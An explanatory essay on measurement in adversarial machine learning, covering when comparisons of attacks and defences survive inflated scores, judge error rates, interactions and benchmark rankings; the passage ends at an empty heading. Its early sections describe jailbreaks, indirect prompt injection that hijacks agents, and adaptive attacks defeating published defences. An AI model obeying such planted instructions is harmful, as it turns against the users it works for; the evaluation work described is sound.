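# Relative and absolute results in adversarial machine learning: when comparisons of attacks and defences stay valid though the scores are inflated

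## What is the difference between an absolute and a relative result?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Much of its evidence consists of scores, such as the share of attacks that succeed or the share of inputs that a defended system still handles correctly. An absolute result is a claim about the level of a score, for example that an attack succeeds 40% of the time. A relative result is a claim about the order of two or more scores or the difference between them, for example that the attack succeeds more often against one defence than against another. The distinction matters because the levels are often wrong, and researchers who concede this commonly argue that their comparisons still hold because the same error affects everything they compared.

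### Attacks and scores

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. Classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, have labelled altered images of stop signs as speed limit signs.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a language model's output, typically to make the model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

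Prompt injection works because many applications combine trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single input. In the indirect form, an attacker plants instructions in an email, a file or a web page, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) follows them when it reads them while working for someone else.

These definitions follow the glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the language model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user.

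To get a score, a researcher collects test cases, such as images with known labels or a list of harmful requests. The attack turns each case into an input, the defended model responds, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The score is the average of the verdicts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) writes these steps in symbols for jailbreaks: an attack J turns a harmful question q into a prompt p = J(q), the model M returns a response r = M(p), and an evaluator E gives a verdict on the pair (q, r).

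Judging is easy for image classifiers, because the judge only compares the model's label with the correct one. For language models, the judge has to interpret free text, and it may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. The difficulty for agents is somewhere in between. In a typical test, described by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the agent receives a legitimate task, encounters planted instructions along the way, and counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

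A configuration is one complete combination of model, defence, attack and settings that receives a score. The arms of a comparison are the configurations that a researcher compares. The literature mostly uses two scores. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the experimenter counts as achieved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate usually counts goals and not attacks. If a researcher tries one harmful request ten times and one try works, the request counts as a full success. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a higher value is better for the defender, whereas a higher ASR is better for the attacker.

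Neither number means much without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For image classifiers, the threat model can be very precise. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking of defended classifiers. On one of its leaderboards, the attacker knows everything about the classifier but may change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

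A score is meant to estimate a quantity in the world, called the estimand. For robust accuracy, Croce and colleagues define the estimand as the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. In general nobody can compute this exactly, so researchers run a particular attack and count the inputs on which it fails. For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand as the probability that an attack, under the threat model's conditions, achieves a goal drawn from the whole population of goals that matter, by the true standard of success. In an experiment, researchers replace that population with a finite list of prompts and the true standard with a judge. Either replacement can make the score differ from the estimand.

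### Three claims from one table

Suppose a researcher runs two attacks, P and Q, against two defences, X and Y, on the same 200 harmful requests. The figures below are invented.

| ASR on 200 requests | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 12% | 20% |
| Attack Q | 40% | 64% |

An absolute result is a claim about the level of a score, and it needs only one cell of the table. For example, attack Q succeeds against defence X on 40% of requests (80 of the 200).

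A claim about the size of a difference depends on two cells and a scale. Replacing defence X with defence Y raises the ASR from 12% to 20% under attack P and from 40% to 64% under attack Q. The gap between the defences is three times as large under Q in percentage points (24 versus 8), but slightly smaller as a ratio (1.6 versus about 1.7). A paper that reports only that the gap "grew" under the stronger attack omits the scale, which the reader needs to interpret the claim.

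A claim about order depends only on which cell is larger. Defence X does better than defence Y under both attacks, and attack Q does better than attack P against both defences.

The order can be worked out from the differences, and the differences from the levels, but not the reverse. If the true success rates were 6%, 10%, 20% and 32%, half the reported rate in every cell, all four levels and the differences in points would be wrong, but the order would still be right. This is why a relative result can be correct when the absolute one is wrong, and why an order carries much less information than the levels do.

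A relative result worth arguing about is a claim about the estimands, and the scores are only evidence for it. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak scores 0.65 where an older one scores 0.40. The comparison is safe as a description of what happened in that experiment, but the team will usually want to say that the new jailbreak is better, which is a claim about the estimands. Similarly, a higher survival rate among the patients in a medical trial is a fact about those patients, and preferring the treatment because of it requires a further inference.

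### Inflation in both directions

Inflation is the amount by which a reported score exceeds the quantity it should measure. A weak attack inflates a defence's robustness score, and a lenient judge or a large number of attempts inflates an attack's success rate.

Weak attacks inflate measured robustness because a failed attack does not prove that no attack would have worked. Croce and colleagues note that any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a badly tuned one can leave that bound far too high. The usual cause is a static attack, which the researcher fixes in advance without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack takes account of how the defence works. CAISI found this effect in an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of late 2024. The best existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and the best attack that red-teamers developed for that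 model hijacked it in 81%. Nasr and colleagues report the same pattern for 12 published defences. Most had first claimed near-zero attack success, but adaptive attacks then succeeded against them more than 90% of the time.

On the attacker's side there are at least four sources of inflation:

- **A lenient judge.** Every failed attack that the judge wrongly passes goes straight into the ASR, as Mu notes, and Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that the evaluation methods then in use significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked by the standard of human judgement.
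- **Many attempts that count as one.** If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so that a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% after 90 tries, in the example of Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.
- **Selection of the best variant.** *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the case of two attacks with headline rates of 80% and 50%, where the first figure is the best result among many variants and the second is close to the average of its variants.
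- **Harmless test cases.** When Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that an earlier benchmark had filed as forbidden political activity, they judged that an answer would clearly break the provider's policy in one case, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly acceptable.

Changing only how responses are judged can move an attack's score across almost the whole scale. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a language with little training data. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model also judged how specific and convincing the response was. Many of the responses had only translated the request back into English.

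Whether a score is inflated depends on what it is meant to estimate. When CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The 80% figure is too high as an estimate of what a single attempt achieves, but 57% is too low for a patient attacker who can easily retry. CAISI's staff suggest that the figure from repeated attempts may be more realistic. One experiment can also contain errors in both directions, because a weak attack lowers the ASR and a lenient judge raises it, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

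### The claim that comparisons survive

The standard reply to this is that an error common to all arms does not affect the comparison between them. Franco (2026) makes this argument about as strongly as anyone in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The study attacked three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) with the same 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, agreed that the response was harmful. The judges differed considerably in strictness, and Franco accepts that this shifts the absolute rates. But because the panel was the same for every model, Franco argues that its biases "leave the between-model gaps intact".

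There are good reasons to trust a comparison even when the scores are inflated. A researcher who changes one component and holds the test cases, the judge and the number of attempts constant has run a controlled experiment, which is how other sciences cope with imperfect instruments. The error does not have to be small. If the judge in the invented table wrongly added ten percentage points to each of the four cells, the differences in points would still be exactly right, even though every level was wrong. The order is more robust still, since it survives any error that does not push a lower score above a higher one. Carlini and colleagues observe that worst-case robustness is usually intractable to compute, so requiring researchers to get the levels right before they compare anything would forbid most of the comparisons in the field. Some researchers add a safeguard. *ATTCK-R* (2026), for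 example, also requires the gaps to exceed the judge's error rate.

Researchers can use the same judge for every arm, but its error rate may still differ between arms because it is judging different responses, so somebody has to check. Likewise, using the same attack against different defences doesn't guarantee the same error. Franco ran a check by varying the number of judges who had to agree. When one vote out of five was enough, Opus 4.8 was slightly more vulnerable than Fable 5.1 (10.39% against 9.91%), but when four were required, it was clearly less vulnerable (5.76% against 8.19%). Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every setting. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 therefore depended on the voting threshold, even though all three models faced an identical panel.

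### Who needs an order and who needs a level

Much research needs only the order of the results. In an ablation, a researcher removes one part of a method and reruns the experiment, and the direction of the change shows whether that part was helping. Choosing between methods is similar. Nguyen and colleagues describe benchmarks as a way to choose attacks for safety testing and to find out whether defences reduce failures, and a team that can run only one attack mainly wants to know which is the strongest. If a defence slows the product down or makes it refuse legitimate requests, the developers also need to know the size of the improvement so they can weigh it against these drawbacks.

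Decisions about whether to release a model require an absolute result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its High capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a ranking cannot establish whether a risk is small enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, records a similar decision about capability. The company concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Evidence that Astra was more capable than its predecessors would not have been enough to support that conclusion.

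The two groups are harder to separate than they look. Carlini and colleagues list three reasons to evaluate robustness: to defend a system against real attackers, to test how an algorithm behaves in the worst case, and to track the progress of machine learning towards human abilities. They hold that all three require some sense of how vulnerable a system is at most, even the third, which seems to need only a ranking. The need is plain when defending against real attackers. Fable 5 was the most robust model in Franco's study however many judges had to agree, yet it still gave 426 harmful responses in 15,652 attempts when four votes were required. At a rate like that, a service that handles millions of conversations a day would produce harmful responses steadily.

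## Under what conditions does a shared error cancel out?

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are quantities whose comparison bears on the claim the researcher wants to make. The second, measurement validity, is that the scores measure those estimands accurately.

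A comparison can lack conceptual coherence even if nobody makes a measurement error. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical study that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. A larger sample would not fix the comparison. They found the same fault in a published comparison of two jailbreaks. The method with an 89% success rate had drawn 392 responses per request and kept the most promising, while the method with a 31% success rate had drawn one. Comparisons between kinds of harm are doubtful for a similar reason. If a benchmark's requests about adult content are easier than its requests about hate speech, a gap between the two success rates may reflect only that difference in difficulty.

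Using the same procedure in every arm of a comparison does not guarantee that the comparison is valid. If a company runs one benchmark on two versions of its model but has trained the later version on the benchmark's questions, the comparison is invalid even though the procedure is identical. An identical procedure is also not always necessary. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, but the scores can still be comparable if both versions use the same definition of toxic speech.

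The two requirements are sufficient but not necessary, since a ranking can be correct even when every score is wrong. The practical problem is to work out how much error, and what kind, a comparison can have and still be valid.

### The difference in inflation

Each score is the true value plus some inflation, which may be negative. Subtracting the score of one arm from that of another gives

measured gap = true gap + difference in inflation.

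The error cancels completely only if it inflates both scores by the same number of points. It reverses their order only if the lower true score gets more inflation than the higher one, and the extra inflation is larger than the true gap between them.

Suppose an attack's true success rates against two models are 30% and 40%. If inflation adds 25 points to the first score and 20 to the second, the researcher reports 55% and 60%, which halves the gap but keeps the order. If it adds 25 and 10, the researcher reports 55% and 50%, and the order is wrong. The total amount of inflation doesn't determine whether the order is right. Two scores that are both 40 points too high can still be in the right order, but errors of one and four points can reverse the order if the true gap is only two points.

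Arbuzov (2026) applies the same reasoning to leaderboards in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of how groups of fallible judges make decisions. When the same judges score every model, a bias that raises all the scores equally cannot change the winner, but a bias towards particular models can. Adding judges helps only to the extent that their biases differ. In Arbuzov's model, twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would.

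*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule formally for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Its example is a judge that favours elaborate answers. The judge will rank a worse but more elaborate answer above a better one whenever the gap in quality is smaller than the advantage from elaboration. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, because they converge on the wrong order.

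Xu and colleagues also proved that the bias cannot be detected from the verdicts alone, because a large difference in quality with little bias fits any set of verdicts exactly as well as a small difference with a lot of bias. When they tested this on 48 pools of verdicts from real judges, changing the assumed bias did not affect how well the model fitted the data, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Separating bias from quality requires other information, such as a few answers with trusted labels, or the same content written in both a plain and an elaborate version. A repeatable ranking in an adversarial experiment is therefore not evidence that the scores are equally inflated.

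### A judge with equal error rates

Researchers who say that a judge treats all arms alike may mean that its error rates are the same in each. Equal error rates do not produce equal inflation, as a count of the verdicts makes clear. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge correctly passes a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of the real failures, so the expected score is

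E(ASR) = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *a*.

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and an experiment has 200 requests per arm. In the first arm, the attack truly succeeds on 20% of requests. The judge passes 36 of the 40 real successes and 48 of the 160 failures, so the measured rate is 84 of 200, or 42%. In the second arm, the true rate is 40%. The judge passes 72 of the 80 successes and 36 of the 120 failures, so the measured rate is 108 of 200, or 54%. The order is right, but the gap has fallen from 20 points to 12 and the ratio from 2 to 1.29.

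The judge was equally error-prone in both arms, but the inflation was 22 points in the first and 14 in the second, because an arm with fewer real successes has more failures for the judge to pass by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a judge with the same error rates as their example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. This judge's scores are too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. As the true rate rises from 0% to 100%, the expected score rises only from 30% to 90%.

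Real judges compress their scores in a similar way. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) compared the scores that three vision-language models gave to answers about images with those of human graders. All three models gave poor answers too many points and the best answers too few.

Subtracting the formula for one arm from the formula for the other removes the FPR term that stands alone:

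measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reaches the same result and uses the factor TPR − FPR (Youden's J) as a measure of the judge's quality. The gap keeps its sign as long as the TPR exceeds the FPR. If the two are equal, the verdicts carry no information and every arm has the same expected score. For example, a judge that passes everything gives every arm 100%. If the FPR is larger, the order reverses.

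When the error rates are equal on both sides of a comparison and the judge is better than chance, the expected gap in the scores has the same direction as the true gap and is no larger. Medical statisticians rely on a similar result when they sort trial patients into responders and non-responders. According to *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, misclassifying patients at the same rate in both arms makes the treatment look less effective than it is, whether the researcher reports a difference or a ratio.

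Identical error rates across models would preserve the order of the models but shrink the gaps between them. Franco therefore goes too far in arguing that a shared panel of judges leaves the gaps "intact". The shrinkage also undermines any finding that two defences perform equally well. With a true positive rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.4, a true gap of 20 points becomes a gap of 2, which an experiment of ordinary size would probably miss.

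If the error rates are known, a researcher can reverse the distortion by solving the formula for the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the first arm above, this gives (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.20, the correct value. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction and estimate the error rates from a set of responses that humans have also labelled. The correction restores the size of the gap between the arms, but it cannot change their order if both arms use the same pair of error rates. In that case it only divides the measured gap by TPR − FPR, which is positive for any judge that does better than chance.

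### A judge with unequal error rates

Now suppose the judge's FPR is only 0.05 in the second arm and nothing else changes. It still passes 72 of the 80 real successes, but only 6 of the 120 failures. The score is 78 of 200, or 39%, which is below the first arm's 42%, so the attack that works twice as often appears to be the weaker one. The judge's errors raise the first arm's score by 22 points and lower the second's by 1, and this difference of 23 points exceeds the true gap of 20. The order flips whenever the second arm's FPR is below 0.10.

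In general, with TPR and FPR standing for the judge's rates in the first arm, and *a*₂ for the true success rate in the second,

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap + (difference in TPR) × *a*₂ + (difference in FPR) × (1 − *a*₂).

The last two terms vanish when the error rates are equal. Their weights depend on how often the attack works. If it truly succeeds on 5% of requests, an FPR that is 2 points higher adds 1.9 points to the score, while a TPR that is 20 points higher adds only 1 point. Most attacks fail against strong defences, so comparisons between these defences are very sensitive to false positives.

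A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make the comparison between them misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that are equally vulnerable, with a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected scores are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. Accuracy treats missed and false successes as equally bad, but a missed success lowers the ASR and a false success raises it. Youden's J (TPR − FPR) is 0.60 for both systems, so comparing it would not reveal the problem either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a related result that a judge's bias can change a ranking even when its accuracy is high.

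Fiedler's experiments show both outcomes on real data. They measure correct answers rather than attacks, but the arithmetic is the same. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. A third model, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the correct answer.

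In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and Qwen's 71.8%, but the judge's verdicts put them at 69.9% and 82.6%. The judge marked nearly all of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only about three quarters of Gemma's. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on Qwen alone widened the false gap from 12.7 points to 33.

In law, the levels were much further off. True accuracies of 33.4% and 30.8% were estimated at 72.3% and 69.8%, yet the estimated gap was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. Fiedler attributes the match to coincidence, and the formula supports that reading. The judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by less than 0.2 for both models, so if its error rates had been the same for both, the gap would have shrunk to about half a point or less. With Gemma 4 31B, a judge that was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the same two models came out in the wrong order,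 4 points apart, although the confidence interval just included zero. A gap that matches the truth in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that the method will get the next one right.

### Order, differences and ratios

Judges are only one source of distortion, so a more general classification helps. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by the changes they can undergo without losing their meaning. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any change that preserves order. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, allows multiplication by a constant and the addition of another, which is how Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, allows only multiplication by a constant.

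The table below shows how each of these changes, treated as an error, would alter true success rates of 20% and 40%. The last row assumes that each try has the same independent chance of success.

| Distortion, the same in both arms | Scores | Order | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% and 40% | correct | 20 points | 2 |
| Adds 10 points | 30% and 50% | correct | 20 points | 1.67 |
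| Halves the score | 10% and 20% | correct | 10 points | 2 |
| Judge with TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3 | 42% and 54% | correct | 12 points | 1.29 |
| Counts the best of five tries | 67% and 92% | correct | 25 points | 1.37 |

Any increasing transformation preserves the order of the scores, though it may compress scores near 0% or 100% so much that the arms become hard to tell apart. Of the distortions in the table, only the shift preserves the difference in percentage points, and only the common factor preserves the ratio.

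Papers in this field often report that a defence cuts the success rate by some factor. That factor is reliable only if the judge never counts a failed attack as a success. With an FPR of zero, the formula reduces to TPR × *a*, and the TPR cancels when one score is divided by the other. Even a small FPR distorts the ratio when success is rare. Suppose a defence truly cuts the success rate from 10% to 2%, a factor of 5. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01 would give expected scores of 9.9% and 2.8%, a factor of about 3.6.

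Vaccine studies face the same difficulty because they also estimate a ratio between two small rates. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated such studies with imperfect tests for the disease. When the test produced no false positives and missed cases equally often in both groups, the estimated odds ratio was within about 3% of the true one. When 1% of healthy people tested positive, the median error ranged from 8% to 38% across the scenarios and always made the vaccine look less effective.

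A weak attack on an image classifier resembles a judge with no false positives, since every success it reports is real but it misses some inputs that a better attack would break. If it finds the same share of the breakable inputs in both arms of a comparison, the measured success rates are too low but their order and ratio are right. If the shares differ, the order can flip. Suppose defence X is breakable on 60% of inputs and defence Y on 50%, and the attack finds half of the breakable inputs for X but nine tenths for Y. The measured robust accuracy is then 70% for X and 55% for Y, whereas the true figures are 40% and 50%.

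An increasing transformation of the scores for individual responses preserves their order, but it can change which attack has the higher average. Suppose a judge grades the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Attack P gets a 3 on every request, while attack Q gets a 1 on half of them and a 4 on the rest, so P leads by 3 to 2.5. A second judge puts all the responses in the same order but gives a 2 where the first gave a 3, and a 5 where the first gave a 4. Now Q leads by 3 to 2. Stevens warned that means computed on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal.

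### Claims that a defence helps more against one attack than another

Many papers go beyond an ordering and report that a defence helps more against attack A than against attack B. Statisticians call this an interaction. It compares two differences, so it depends on four scores and on the inflation in each.

In the invented example below, the defence truly lowers A's success rate by 20 points and B's by 15.

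| | A without defence | A with defence | Reduction | B without defence | B with defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates, one try | 60% | 40% | 20 | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| Judge with TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3 | 66% | 54% | 12 | 48% | 39% | 9 |
| Same judge, but FPR 0.26 for B with defence | 66% | 54% | 12 | 48% | 35.6% | 12.4 |
| Best of five tries | 99.0% | 92.2% | 6.8 | 83.2% | 55.6% | 27.6 |

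If the judge's error rates are the same in all four cells, both reductions shrink by the same factor and the conclusion still holds. But lowering the FPR by four points in a single cell reverses the conclusion, whereas in the earlier example with two arms, one arm's FPR had to fall by more than 20 points to reverse the order. The simple orderings still hold here, as the defence helps against both attacks and A is stronger than B with or without the defence.

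The last row involves no measurement error, because counting the best of five tries is a legitimate way to define success. By that definition, the defence helps far more against B, because A succeeds so often that five tries nearly always include a success, with or without the defence. Even the true rates in the top row support two answers, since the defence removes a third of A's successes and half of B's.

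*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes this problem in psychology experiments that use recall rates to infer the quality of information in memory. Nobody knows the exact curve that relates the two. Loftus took one set of recall rates, in which forgetting seemed faster in one condition than in the other, and drew four possible curves. Forgetting really was faster in that condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under another, and slower under the fourth. The simpler conclusions, that one condition led to better memory and that memory declined over time, held under all four.

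*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the point with a 100 km car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal changes in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. So the effect of accelerating depends on the initial speed if we measure time, but not if we measure speed. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* notes that such problems affect outcomes with only two values and scales with a floor and a ceiling. An attack success rate has both features. If an attack succeeds 15% of the time, no defence can lower its success rate by 20 percentage points.

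Some interactions survive any increasing transformation of the scores. If a defence lowers one attack's success rate and raises another's, the transformed scores will still show a fall and a rise, because the transformation preserves order. Other interactions can be shown to survive if we know which way the transformation curves. Counting the best of several tries compresses differences near the top of the scale, so if the larger of two gaps is still the one at higher success rates, Loftus's analysis implies that the corresponding gap for single tries is also larger.

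Loftus takes a further test for larger tables from measurement theory. The numbers below are his, presented here as success rates of three attacks against three defences.

| | Attack U | Attack V | Attack W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence R | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Defence S | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Defence T | 10% | 35% | 55% |

The attacks rank in the same order against every defence, and the defences rank in the same order against every attack, so no rankings cross. If an increasing transformation could remove the interaction, each transformed score would be the sum of one number for the defence and one for the attack. R scores 70% against V and S scores 65% against W, so R + V would be greater than S + W. S scores 45% against U and T scores 35% against V, so S + U would be greater than T + V. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling S and V leaves R + U greater than T + W. But R scores 50%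 against U and T scores 55% against W, so no such transformation exists and the interaction is real. If T scored 40% against W instead, the table would pass this test, and a suitable transformation could remove the interaction. The test assumes that the same curve distorts all nine scores, so a judge that errs more often in one cell than in the others could produce the same contradiction.

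## Why do rankings of ordinary models often survive when their scores do not?

Researchers can test the same models twice to find out how often errors affect every model in a comparison alike. The best evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks, where nobody is trying to make the models fail. Scores on these benchmarks often change a great deal between tests, while the ranking of the models barely changes.

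### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, was the leading benchmark for image classifiers in the 2010s. By the end of the decade, researchers had spent years tuning models against the same public test images, so high scores might have reflected models being fitted to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set the same way as the old one.

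The team took photographs from Flickr, ImageNet's original source, that users had uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 images and selected those that belonged to a given class. The grids included some original ImageNet images, so the team could measure how often workers selected them. The team then chose new images with a similar selection rate and removed mislabelled ones by hand, leaving 10,000.

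Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. The table shows seven of the more than 60 models.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
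| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The changes at the top mean little, since the first two models were only 0.4 points apart on the old test and tied on the new one, with a margin of error of about a point. Across all the models, a straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

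A lead of 10 points on the old test therefore became a lead of about 11 on the new one. Later models lost slightly fewer points than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had inflated their scores in particular. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated every score by about the same amount, but that would not affect the comparisons.

Accuracy more likely fell because the new images were slightly harder. When the team picked the images that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. With the matched selection rates, it was 12 points lower. Both sets came from the same pool and had correct labels, yet the choice between them changed average accuracy by more than the full range separating the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet, the dominant type of image classifier at the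 time. In both cases, the old accuracies still predicted the new ones along a straight line.

Competitions show a similar pattern. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, cite evidence from the competition site Kaggle, where thousands of teams may work on one problem. Teams can tune their entries against the public leaderboard, but their order on it was still a remarkably good guide to their order on hidden data.

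### A dataset designed to be different

The new ImageNet test was a close copy of the old one, and the models had all learned from the original training images. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) removed both similarities in *ImageNot*. Their dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, like the version of ImageNet they compared it with, but its classes are deliberately unrelated to ImageNet's. Software chose the images from a web crawl by comparing their captions with the class definitions. No human checked the labels, so many are wrong. The two datasets look so different that a classifier can tell which one an image comes from 97% of the time.

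Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet (2012) to much more recent ones. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. Each design's accuracy as a multiple of AlexNet's was also nearly the same on both datasets. The lower accuracy on ImageNot doesn't mean the ImageNet scores were inflated in the strict sense, because the models were learning a different task.

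The order of the models survived in both studies, but the gaps between their scores changed in different ways. On the new ImageNet test, the difference between AlexNet and the model that did best on the old test stayed roughly constant (26 points before, 28 after), but the ratio of their scores rose from 1.47 to 1.64. On ImageNot, the ratio between the best and worst designs stayed at about 1.5, while the difference shrank from 28 points to about 20. Neither study therefore supports a general rule that differences or ratios carry over.

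An experimenter who knows the expected ranking may keep adjusting the training until it appears. To guard against this, Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same tuning budget and widened the search for good settings only if some design failed to train at all. Even so, this was a fairly easy test of whether rankings survive, because the nine designs span a decade of progress and many of the gaps between them are large. Some pairs, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, are nearly tied, and Salaudeen and Hardt expect chance variation in training to affect such close comparisons. They also note that earlier work found less stable rankings on some smaller, older datasets.

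Rankings are less secure near the top of the scale. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored existing models with corrected labels. Original accuracy predicted corrected accuracy well for the weaker half of the models, but less well for the stronger half. Several of the stronger models were by then more accurate than the original labels, so scoring against those labels could count a correct answer as an error.

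In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) bases a general account of benchmarks on results like these. In an essay about the book, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, because accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets. On this view, a benchmark with noisy labels and unrealistic images can still show researchers which ideas work better.

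### Why the order survives

One reason is that every model is scored on the same fixed test. The people who chose the new ImageNet images did not tailor them to any particular model, so if the images were harder, they were harder for every model.

Rankings also tend to survive because the models make similar mistakes. Recht and colleagues saw this among convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, and ImageNet models agree with each other more than their accuracies alone would imply. If two models give the same answer on 8,500 of 10,000 images, any wrong labels among those 8,500 change both scores equally, and only the other 1,500 images can affect the difference between their scores. Similarity also limits the damage from reusing a test set, because tuning is less able to favour one model over another.

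The third reason is that accuracy falls in a regular way as a test gets harder. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, which they offer as a possible explanation and not as the true one. Each classifier has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that the classifier gets an image right rises smoothly with the gap between its skill and the image's difficulty. Averaged over the whole test,

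accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Take two classifiers with skills of 1 and 0.5, and a test with μ = 0 and σ = 1. They score 76% and 64%. On a harder test with μ = 0.5, they score 64% and 50%. Both scores have dropped by more than 12 points, but the order must stay the same, because μ and σ are the same for both classifiers and Φ always increases. The weaker classifier also loses slightly more, as happened on the new ImageNet test.

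These explanations all depend on the test having no special connection to any of the models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical account of what benchmark scores can support, states that a score is a sound estimate of performance on new data of the same kind if the test data are independent of the models, drawn at random from a single population, and numerous enough. It adds that some departures from independence do little harm, as the reuse of ImageNet suggests. Wider claims, such as progress in image classification as a whole, need further assumptions, and those assumptions need their own evidence.

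### Language models with unequal preparation

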